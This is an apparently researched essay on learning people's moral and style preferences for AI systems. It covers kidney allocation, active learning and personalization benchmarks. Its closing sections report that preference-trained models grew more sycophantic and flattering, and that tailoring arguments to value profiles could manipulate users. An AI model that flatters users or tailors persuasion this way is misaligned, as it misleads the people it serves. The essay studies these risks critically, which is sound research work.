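In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm and the new one both matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient alike, but the new one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the weights with nearly equal ones in the same order hardly changed the results, so they depend on the order of the raters' preferences rather than their estimated strength.

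The simulations show who would gain and who would lose from the raters' order of priority, but not whether that order is right. Freedman and colleagues call the system a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. One of their reasons is that the people who set priorities should be able to consult experts, for example about the prognosis of a patient with skin cancer in remission. A rater who wrongly assumed that such patients soon die would be missing a relevant fact, as Ben was when he judged the two lies.

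Researchers are still pursuing the general idea. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies it to hearts.

### When the assumptions fail

Systems of this kind usually assume that a person's moral preferences stay the same throughout the questioning and that their answers contain little noise. They also assume that the researchers have listed every relevant feature in advance and that people combine the features in a simple way, such as by taking a weighted sum.

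Adding up weights worked well for the eight kidney patients. A model with one weight each for age, drinking and cancer ranks them in the same order as a model that scores each patient separately. The published table shows a different order, but some of its rows appear to be swapped, judging by the arithmetic. However, this is a weak test of the assumption that weights can be added, because each feature has only two values.

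These assumptions matter even more in active learning, where a system uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. Shenfeld and colleagues' method did this for taste. Active learning is also attractive for moral dilemmas, because people can answer only a limited number before they tire.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when the assumptions are false. They simulated people whose true preferences were known, asked each up to 50 questions, and checked how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 other choices. They compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One picks the pair of options that the current model rates closest to equal. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of a range of plausible preferences and picks the pair on which their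 predictions differ most.

Both methods beat random questions while the simulated people kept to a fixed weighted sum. The table shows what happened when they did not.

| Assumption | How the simulated people broke it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | They switched to new weights partway through | With 5 features, the Bayesian method often recovered and beat random questions. With 10 features and a late switch, both active methods often did no better than random questions, or did worse |
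| Little noise | Random noise affected each answer | The Bayesian method kept its advantage |
| Little noise | The weights themselves varied from question to question | Active learning had almost no advantage |
| Complete list of features | They used features the system did not have | The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage |
| Simple weighing | They followed if-then rules, or let one feature change the importance of another | The advantage was small or absent when the true rule was far from a weighted sum |

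A rater's change of mind is especially harmful in active learning because the system uses old answers to choose new questions. Suppose a rater at first considers everything about each pair of patients, but after 20 questions considers only how long each patient would live. The system will keep choosing questions to estimate weights that the rater no longer uses.

Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could ignore the first few answers or give recent ones more weight. That would help if the rater had been working out their view, but not if they had grown tired, and the repeated kidney choices showed that these cases are hard to tell apart. The simulations also can't show how often real people break the assumptions.

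### How twenty people chose between patients

In a later interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to imagine that they were on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. The participants discussed which features of a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices.

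Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight cannot express. Some cared whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. One participant thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. A single weight on the number of dependents would count the second child as much as the first. A developer could add a yes-or-no feature for having dependents, but only if they knew it was needed.

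Other participants first compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if those numbers were close. Some thought dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another.

Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients could change their minds.

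In the interviews, participants also gave different reasons for counting heavy drinking against a patient. Some thought a drinker would take worse care of the new kidney, while others thought that people who had ignored warnings bore some responsibility for their illness. Choices alone would hide this difference, because both groups might choose the same patient every time and a fitted model would then give drinking the same weight for both. But evidence that former drinkers look after their kidneys well should change the first group's minds, though not necessarily the second's.

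Many participants said that adding up weighted features best described how they decided, though they could not give exact weights. This partly supports the usual model, but their reasons for particular choices often didn't fit it. Those reasons may also be unreliable, since people can fluently explain choices they never made. The sample was small, and Keswani and colleagues picked two of the three pairs because people in the earlier kidney study had wavered over them. Easier pairs might have produced simpler reasoning.

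One response is to build models that can learn such rules. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) takes this approach, using the repeated kidney choices and simulated people who follow rules of thumb, such as giving each additional year of life less weight than the one before.

### Values that no single case reveals

A better model of each choice would still miss some values, because people can care about how a rule behaves overall as well as what it does in each case (Flanigan and Si, 2026, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*).

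Suppose a rater wants patients from the city and from the countryside to receive kidneys in fair proportion. She is asked to choose between one patient from each, alike in every other way. Her choice depends on who has received the other kidneys, but the comparison doesn't include that information. She may choose the city patient half the time, and the fitted weight on where patients live will then be zero. If city patients usually gain slightly more years of life, a system with these weights could send them nearly every kidney, despite her preference for a fair proportion.

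Flanigan and Si prove that no number of comparisons between single cases can reveal the most extreme values of this kind, even to someone who suspects that the rater holds them. The developer would have to ask about the rule itself, for example by showing the rater how the rule would allocate a year's kidneys.

Flanigan and Si also distinguish between a rater who can't choose because they are indifferent and one who can't choose because they are torn. If a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, nothing important favours either side. If it will kill either the rater's mother or 1,000 strangers, there are very strong reasons on both sides. Their model therefore keeps two totals, one of the reasons for each option. Both totals are low when the rater is indifferent and high when the rater is torn. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two totals,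 which is near zero in both cases.

In the simulations, letting people say that they could not decide greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. This option would also stop a developer from mistaking a forced guess on a moral question for a considered judgment.

### Examining values in conversation

Another approach is to help people work out what they think before fitting a model to them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this in conversation. It shows a user several varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour, and the user comments on each. A language model then suggests which features the user may be relying on and others they might consider. Users who change their minds can revise their comments. Next, the system asks about the example whose classification is most uncertain.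 Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new cases as this user would.

In the first study, 21 participants watched an agent gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. They differed widely in what they meant by respect. One cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. In the second study, nine participants judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine. All 30 participants had the conversation first and then labelled 50 cases. The researchers used 20 of these to test the system's predictions.

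They compared the system with one that also learned from examples and the user's explanations but did not help the user reflect. On the question of respect, the reflective system was right 68 per cent of the time and the other system 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent. On the car dilemmas, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. The second gain is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 27 percentage points.

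The conversation was most useful when there were few examples. For respect, the reflective system used four examples from each person and did better than a small neural network trained on 30 of that person's labels, which reached 59 per cent. For the car dilemmas, a similar network trained on 30 labels reached 79 per cent, well above the reflective system's 65. (The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date, so a current model might do better.)

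These gains show better prediction but not better judgment, because every test counted the participant's own answer as correct. If reflection had led someone to a worse view of whom a car should kill, a system that predicted that view would have scored just as well.

The reflective system may have made its own task easier by influencing the participants. Several changed their idea of respect after it suggested new features, and then labelled the test cases. Only the reflective system had a record of that conversation, which may explain part of its advantage.

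Reflection more plausibly helped the system fit people's personal values, because a considered answer has more authority there than a first reaction. Participants who saw examples that challenged their first definition often arrived at a fuller one. But Blair and colleagues did not ask them again later, so we don't know whether the new definitions lasted.

### A fair procedure without a known answer

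All these studies test either agreement with raters, as Thurstone's check on his scale of crimes did, or something weaker. Among the weaker tests, Noothigattu and colleagues compared fitted models with each other, and the active learning experiments tried to recover the preferences of simulated people. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) asks how anyone is supposed to know whether such a system's choice is in fact moral. It also notes that one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine said the project was originally meant only to describe people's preferences.

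Noothigattu and colleagues argue that a machine can make ethical decisions by combining people's opinions, even though nobody has agreed on the correct principles. They don't claim to have found the moral truth.

This can be a good defence, because somebody has to decide, and waiting for philosophers to agree would leave the existing rule in place. In many kidney exchanges, that rule is a set of weights chosen by a committee, which Freedman and colleagues describe as often opaque and ad hoc. With a public procedure that gives many people an equal say, patients can find out how the rule was made, and no official's private opinion settles who gets a kidney. Legal limits can take priority over the vote, as they do in Noothigattu and colleagues' proposal. A patient could then think the rule is mistaken and still accept it, as people accept the result of an election they lost.

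The defence depends on people accepting the procedure, and neither of the early studies asked whether they would. In the kidney interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted people to use it cautiously and with a lot of human oversight.

It also depends on the procedure being fair, and averaging weights can be unfair to a minority. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a population of two groups, where everyone in a group has the same weights. Suppose the smaller group has 40 per cent of the people, and the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas. By their formula, the averaged model gives the smaller group's answer in about 37 per cent of the disputed cases. If the groups disagree about five-sixths of all dilemmas, this falls to about 26 per cent, so the minority has the least influence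 when it differs most from the majority.

This still treats the minority better than a separate vote on each dilemma, which the larger group would always win. But it assumes that everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues prove that if both groups misreport their weights to get their way, the larger group wins every disputed case whenever the contest reaches an equilibrium. Choosing one voter at random to decide each case would give the minority its proportionate share and remove the reason to lie, but few patients would want a randomly chosen person to decide whether they get a kidney.

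Even a fair procedure can reproduce a prejudice that most people share. The percentages that Freedman and colleagues published imply that their raters chose the 30-year-old in about 84 per cent of comparisons with a 70-year-old. The raters may have had the respectable reason that a younger patient would gain more years of life, or they may have thought less of old people. Their choices would look the same either way, and the algorithm would repeatedly favour younger patients when breaking ties.

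Like training, a decision rule can magnify a slight prejudice. If the average weights imply that a typical voter would spare a woman rather than a man 51 per cent of the time, a car that always chooses the option with the higher score would spare the woman every time, other things being equal.

Leaving out a feature only partly removes prejudice from the learned judgments. Freedman and colleagues left out race, which most people in their first survey did not consider an acceptable basis for priority, but they warn that subtler biases could remain. This method only works for prejudices that people recognise and reject. Others would pass the same survey, as age did, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against.

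Discussion, a right of appeal, or protections that no vote can override would improve the procedure, but somebody would still have to decide which results of the vote are unacceptable. A hospital might forbid the use of age because it thinks old people deserve an equal chance. The hospital could not have learned this from the raters' comparisons, which favoured the young.

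## Whether methods that work on style also work on values

Personalization methods have had some success with pictures and app screens, and a developer might hope that the same methods will learn people's values. The argument would run as follows:

1. A method can predict people's choices about style from a few comparisons.
2. Comparisons about values have the same form as comparisons about style.
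3. A method succeeds if it predicts the rater's choices.
4. So the method will also succeed on values.

"Succeed on values" could mean any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A developer could ask Nina, who likes short recipes, to choose between pairs of letters, fit the same kind of model to those choices, and predict her next one. Or the developer could try to predict her choice of letter from her recipe choices alone. Or the developer could hope that an assistant trained on her choices will send the right letter.

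### How well the premises hold

A few comparisons are enough to predict style on some tests but not on others. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports 92.3 per cent accuracy at predicting personal writing preferences in genres missing from its training data, compared with 64.3 per cent for a general reward model. But PAMELA, the image model, did little better than chance at predicting new users' choices on pairs that people disagreed about.

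Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalization methods on three datasets and found that the benefit of personalizing depended mainly on how much the raters disagreed. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the five raters mostly agreed, personalization added little. Where simulated users had sharply opposed preferences, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36 per cent. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, one method was nearly as accurate as models trained on each user's full data, but these users were simulated and never contradicted themselves.

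The premise about form is true of the data, since both kinds of record consist of two options and a choice. But it doesn't cover how people reach the choice, and the kidney interviews showed that many people use thresholds and rules that a weighted sum does not capture. Style and values also differ in how often they matter. If Nina likes short answers, that affects nearly everything an assistant writes for her, but her views on parental authority are relevant to very few questions, so a system has to recognise those questions before it can apply her views.

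The premise about success is nearly true for taste, since users have authority over their own taste. For personal values, it holds only if the choice expresses what the person considers important. If the goal is to learn what is right, the premise is false unless individual subjectivism is true.

### Finding the values that matter

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test in which values and style vary independently. They took 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey about subjects such as religion, national pride and respect for authority. They combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences (long or short, easy or difficult to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold) to create 288 simulated users.

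The researchers matched 24 statements from the survey with questions that people had asked AI models, such as "Do you consider family important?" GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question that leaned towards opposite sides, then rewrote them in different styles. Combining the users, questions and styles produced 165,888 comparisons. In four of the six kinds of pair, the answers took different positions, and the correct choice was the one closer to the user's values. In the other two, both answers took the same position, and the correct choice was the one in the user's preferred style.

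Ghate and colleagues tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges. The best model chose correctly 42 per cent of the time without information about the user, and just under 75 per cent with the user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99 per cent.

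The 99 per cent is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly from the relevant statements. The 75 per cent is more informative, because the full profile contained everything the models needed, but they often failed to apply it. For example, one simulated user said that God was not important in their life but also valued traditional norms for children. GPT-4.1-Mini chose an answer that affirmed faith when it had to decide immediately, and the correct, more secular answer when it reasoned first. Reasoning before answering raised its accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points when it had information about values, but two of the other judges did not improve.

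The models also responded more to style than to values. In some pairs, one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted their preferred style, and the instructions did not say which should take priority. On average, the models chose the style match roughly two times in three, a margin of about 33 percentage points. The largest margin was 46.6 points. The number of value statements does not explain this bias, because it remained when Ghate and colleagues gave the models four statements of each kind.

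Real users might also put style first sometimes, and nobody asked them what they would choose in these conflicts. Still, if a user has firm religious convictions and a mild liking for short answers, a system with this bias would often choose a short answer over one that fits those convictions. A developer who tested the system only on pairs in which both answers take the same position would not notice the problem.

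All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may find the relevant facts more reliably. But a different test, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), suggests that newer models still have the same general difficulty. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model tested, did not exceed 76 per cent accuracy in any subject area.

The models in Ghate and colleagues' test read a description of the user instead of learning from the user's comparisons. The results therefore show that knowing someone's values is not enough to predict their choices, but they don't show how well a model could learn those values from choices. The test also can't show whether an answer was morally right, because it counts whichever answer fits the user's values as correct.

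If the difficulty lies in finding the relevant values, selecting them beforehand should help. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried this with 152 real people's answers to a questionnaire that measures 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and power. They chose the most varied profiles from a representative American sample of 959. For each request, a language model gives every value v a relevance score r(v) of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by u(v), which is how important the user considers the value compared with their own average:

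s(v) = u(v) × r(v)

It then prompts the assistant to emphasize the two values with the highest results and give less weight to relevant values that the user ranks below average.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ailing parent. Achievement and caring both have a relevance of 1, and tradition has 0.5. The user's scores are 0.8 for achievement, −0.3 for caring and 1.2 for tradition. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6, so the assistant would emphasize achievement and tradition and play down caring. A high score for adventure would have no effect if the request did not involve adventure.

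Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated the order of these ratings with the order of the user's priorities.

| What the assistant had | Correlation with the user's priorities |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
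| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| Selected values only | 0.37 |
| Selected values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Demographic information had almost no effect, and the selected values worked better than the full profile. The extra training used pairs of responses, one that expressed the value strongly and one that didn't. Developers use the same comparison-based training for style, and here it clearly changed which values the responses expressed. But the winner of each pair depended on which value the researchers wanted to teach, not on a rater's choice. The system learned each user's priorities from a questionnaire.

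Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they did not aim to predict users' choices. None of the 152 people judged the responses written for them. When other people rated a sample of responses, they rated the selected values as only 0.19 points stronger, on a six-point scale, in responses written with those values in the prompt. The researchers did not ask people to rate the values in responses from the models with extra training, so the correlation of 0.52 is based on the language model's ratings.

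Users who cared most about power, status or achievement got the poorest fit. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because language models give cautious and considerate responses by default. The poor fit is a failure if the goal is to match each person's values, but if the goal is to do what is right, it depends on the request. An ambitious person choosing between two jobs has reason to complain about an assistant that keeps recommending modesty, but Dev does not have the same complaint if it won't help him cheat an old man.

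### Conversations about values and controversies

Real users' choices provide a better test of whether one method works on both style and values. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues went back to 530 of the people who had supplied the PRISM feedback about two years earlier. Each person talked with four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which: the generic model, a version trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM comparisons, a personalized version with similar training that also learned a short code for each person, and the generic model with a written description of the user in its instructions.

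After seeing one reply from each version, people preferred the personalized one 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 per cent, the generic one 22.0 per cent and the one with a description 17.7 per cent. They then continued the conversations and rated them from 0 to 100. Compared with the generic version, the personalized one scored 5.8 points higher and the pooled one 4.3 points higher, so most of the improvement came from learning what people generally liked. In direct comparisons after full conversations, the personalized version beat the pooled one about 51 per cent of the time.

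Each participant had four conversations: one about anything they liked, one about something important to them or their values, one about a controversial subject, and one about their emotional wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preference for the trained versions over the generic one did not differ significantly between these topics. They did not separately test whether the advantage of personalization over pooling varied by topic, but this can be calculated from their estimates.

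| Conversation | Personalized minus generic | Pooled minus generic | Personalized minus pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 3.7 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Values | 6.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Controversy | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

Personalization seems to have helped slightly more when people discussed values or controversies than when they could choose any subject. But each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that the method did not fail on these topics.

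The ratings also don't show that the model had learned anyone's values. A person discussing immigration may prefer a reply because it agrees with them, is longer, or mentions their own town. The odds that people would choose the first reply were 57% higher for each additional 100 characters it contained.

Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict individual rankings from the four conversations and the person's profile, which included their own account of their values. It identified the person's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy did not differ detectably between conversations about values and those on other topics. For comparison, the version a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might come closer to that figure.

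Research on whole populations provides more evidence that morality differs from other subjects. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of five countries (the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy) on people's choices between AI responses. They added machine-written explanations of why someone might have made each choice, based on theories of personality, culture, values, moral intuitions and beliefs about the world. They then had each model answer survey questions as many different people from its country, and scored how closely the distribution of its answers matched the real one, with 1 being a perfect match.

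On the moral questions, the American model scored 0.80, compared with 0.50 for the model it was built from. So training on ordinary comparisons, with added explanations, can bring a model much closer to a population's moral opinions. Compared with generic explanations, the psychological explanations improved the match on personality, culture and values in all five countries. But on morality, they improved it only in the United States and Italy, and made it slightly worse in India, Brazil and France.

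Dey and colleagues suggest that demographic details and general psychological traits may not explain why people in the same country disagree, because people's moral judgments depend heavily on how someone describes the situation. They did not test this explanation. Their models also did well on one moral task, simulating people's answers to the Moral Machine, where psychological explanations improved results by nearly 20 per cent over generic ones.

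Even a perfect model of a country would not predict what Nina would do. If 60 per cent of people in her country would send the comforting letter, 60 per cent of the simulated people would too, but Nina could be in either group. Together, these studies make it plausible that methods developed for style can learn something about people's values from suitable data. None of them fitted a model to individuals' choices between moral positions while keeping style constant, so they do not show how well such a model would do.

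### Predicting values from style choices

A much bolder claim is that a model trained only on someone's style choices could predict their value choices. Suppose a person's score for an answer has one part for style and one for values:

r(x) = w · S(x) + v · M(x)

S(x) lists the answer's style features, M(x) lists the values it expresses, and w and v are the person's weights on them. If two answers express the same values, M is the same for both, so the values term cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula and v has no effect on the choice. Even a million such comparisons would therefore provide no information about v, although they would let us estimate w very precisely.

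A model can get around this only if taste and values are correlated across people. Suppose 60 per cent of people who like warm answers would send the comforting letter, compared with 40 per cent of people who like cool ones. A model whose only information about Nina is that she likes warm answers could then predict that she would send the comforting letter, because most people with her taste would. The same prediction would be wrong for 40 per cent of them.

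No published study seems to train a model on people's style choices and test it on the same people's value choices. Ghate and colleagues paired every set of values with every set of style preferences in their simulated users, so style carries no information about values in their data, and the data cannot show whether it does in real people. A direct test would have each participant compare answers that differ only in style, then answers that differ only in position. It would also need to compare the style-trained model's predictions with those of a pooled model, since many value choices can be predicted from majority opinion alone.

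The closest evidence is about less ambitious kinds of transfer, and it is not encouraging. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones, then tested the large models on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One large model beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new comparisons from the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another. The researchers think such models may learn the peculiarities of one dataset instead of more general features.

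Their remedy penalizes the model during training for moving its internal representations too far from where they started. This usually helped, but not always. One model trained with the penalty slightly outperformed its teacher on its own helpfulness dataset and did 4.7 points better on a second, but 2.6 points worse on a third. If what a reward model learns about helpfulness doesn't reliably transfer between datasets, we have little reason to expect a preference for short recipes to transfer to a question about honesty.

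Training on style can still affect how a model handles moral questions, sometimes for the worse. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already did well on tests of safety and reasoning, then trained copies of it on individual users' comparisons. One dataset consisted of simulated users who wanted different levels of expertise and detail and different styles. The models trained on these users predicted their choices better but became substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning. Across the datasets, performance on those tests fell by up to 20 per cent. It hardly changed on the Reddit summaries, where there was little individual taste to learn.

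The model probably lost some of its earlier training as it adapted to narrow new data. The result does not mean that people who like detailed answers have dangerous values. Penalizing changes in the model's internal representations, as Le and colleagues did, might limit the damage, but they did not test this on personalization. The size of the effect today is uncertain because Dong and colleagues used models based on LLaMA-2, from 2023, and measured how well the reward models judged responses, not how an assistant trained with them would behave. A developer who personalizes only style should still check the model's judgments about safety.

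### What a successful prediction would show

Judging a method by how well it predicts people's choices causes trouble even before anyone asks what is right. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations for several traits, including sycophancy, which covered flattery and avoiding disagreement as well as agreeing too readily. The two versions trained further on PRISM comparisons scored 0.5 points higher on sycophancy than the others, on a ten-point scale. They were also more likely to act like a friend and claim shared experiences. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

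Whether this is a mistake depends on what the user asks. If a user enjoys compliments with a recipe, it is reasonable to include them, although Kirk and colleagues worry that friendly, flattering systems may harm users over months or years. Suppose the same user asks whether it was wrong to lie to a friend, and gives a high rating to a reply that says it was fine. A model that predicts this rating has learned that the user likes reassurance. But the user may still believe that honesty matters and, after thinking about it, wish the reply had said so. In that case, the model has predicted the rating correctly without learning the user's values.

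A developer could reduce this problem by asking users to compare two replies that are equally friendly but take different positions, giving them time to think, and asking again later. But even perfect predictions of their considered answers would not be evidence that the resulting behaviour is right.

No study here tests that claim. Kirk and colleagues measured what users preferred, Dey and colleagues measured agreement with surveys, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured agreement with a questionnaire whose values they describe as neither good nor bad in themselves. If Dev's profile put power far above caring, a system that fitted it perfectly would emphasize power when he asked about an old man's savings, and it would get the best possible score for fit.

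### Personalizing style freely and values within limits

One appealing compromise is for a system to personalize style freely, but values only within limits that apply to everyone. It would give Nina short recipes and Omar illustrated ones. It could give an ambitious user and a family-minded user different advice about a job abroad. It would not help Dev cheat anyone, regardless of his profile.

This arrangement respects users' authority over their own tastes and their strong claim to live by their own values, while the limits protect people outside the conversation. It would also affect many ordinary requests. In a sample of 10,000 real first messages to chatbots, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that 25 per cent of those asking for personal advice involved a conflict between values.

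However, both options in each of their dilemmas are clearly acceptable. They instructed the language model that wrote the dilemmas to make both sides about equally defensible, so that reasonable people could choose either. The results therefore suggest that a system can adjust its advice where several answers are acceptable, but not that it can recognise which answers are unacceptable. Someone has to set those limits, and they can't work them out from users' comparisons.

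"Freely" is also too strong for style, given what happened to the reward models that Dong and colleagues personalized. A developer could address this by testing safety after personalization and rejecting any version that is less safe. A harder objection to answer is that style and moral content are often difficult to separate.

Suppose a user asks whether it would be wrong to help a dying parent end their life. The user likes warm answers, so the assistant begins with sympathy and says how much love the question shows before giving the arguments on both sides. Another user, who likes a reserved tone, gets the same arguments without the opening. Neither answer recommends anything, but the first user may well take the warmth as approval, and the second may take its absence as disapproval.

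Length and confidence raise similar problems. A 50-word answer may have room for only one argument, and the choice of argument affects the answer's moral content. Ghate and colleagues treat confidence as a matter of style, which makes sense for a question about boiling eggs. But in an answer about assisted dying, the level of confidence is part of what the answer tells the user. A system that learned from Nina's recipes that she likes confident answers could tell her that a disputed moral question is settled.

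In Ghate and colleagues' test, the models were about 3 percentage points less accurate when the answers differed in warmth than when they differed in other styles. The researchers suggest that warmth and coldness made it harder for the models to identify which values an answer expressed. The effect is small, and people who checked a sample of the material judged 98.6 per cent of it valid. Someone writing answers can therefore largely separate style from position if they try to.

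But the selection of conversations probably makes separating values from style look easier than it is. Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 could always identify the right answer, which would tend to remove cases where the style obscured the position. They also acknowledge that the two answers did not always take opposite sides. On abortion, for example, the answer that fitted a user's values less well might simply be more neutral. A firm answer also sounds more confident than a neutral one, so even in this controlled test, a change of position could look much like a change of style.

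A developer could deal with many such cases by settling the content before adjusting the style. Every version of an answer to a contested question would contain the same facts, main objections and recommendation, if there is one. The developer could then show the warm and cool versions to people on both sides of the issue and ask which position each version supports. If readers see the same position in both, users can have whichever tone they like. Otherwise, the tone is part of the moral content, and the common limits should cover it too. In that case, Nina might get confident recipes but more careful answers about assisted dying.

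This would not cover every way of tailoring an answer. An assistant could advise everyone to tell the widow the truth, but defend the advice to one user by appealing to loyalty and to another by appealing to courage. The advice would stay within the limits, but each user would hear the reason most likely to persuade them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that anyone who wants to influence people could use value profiles in this way. They suggest telling users when an answer is tailored to their values, so Nina would at least know Omar might have heard a different argument for the same advice.
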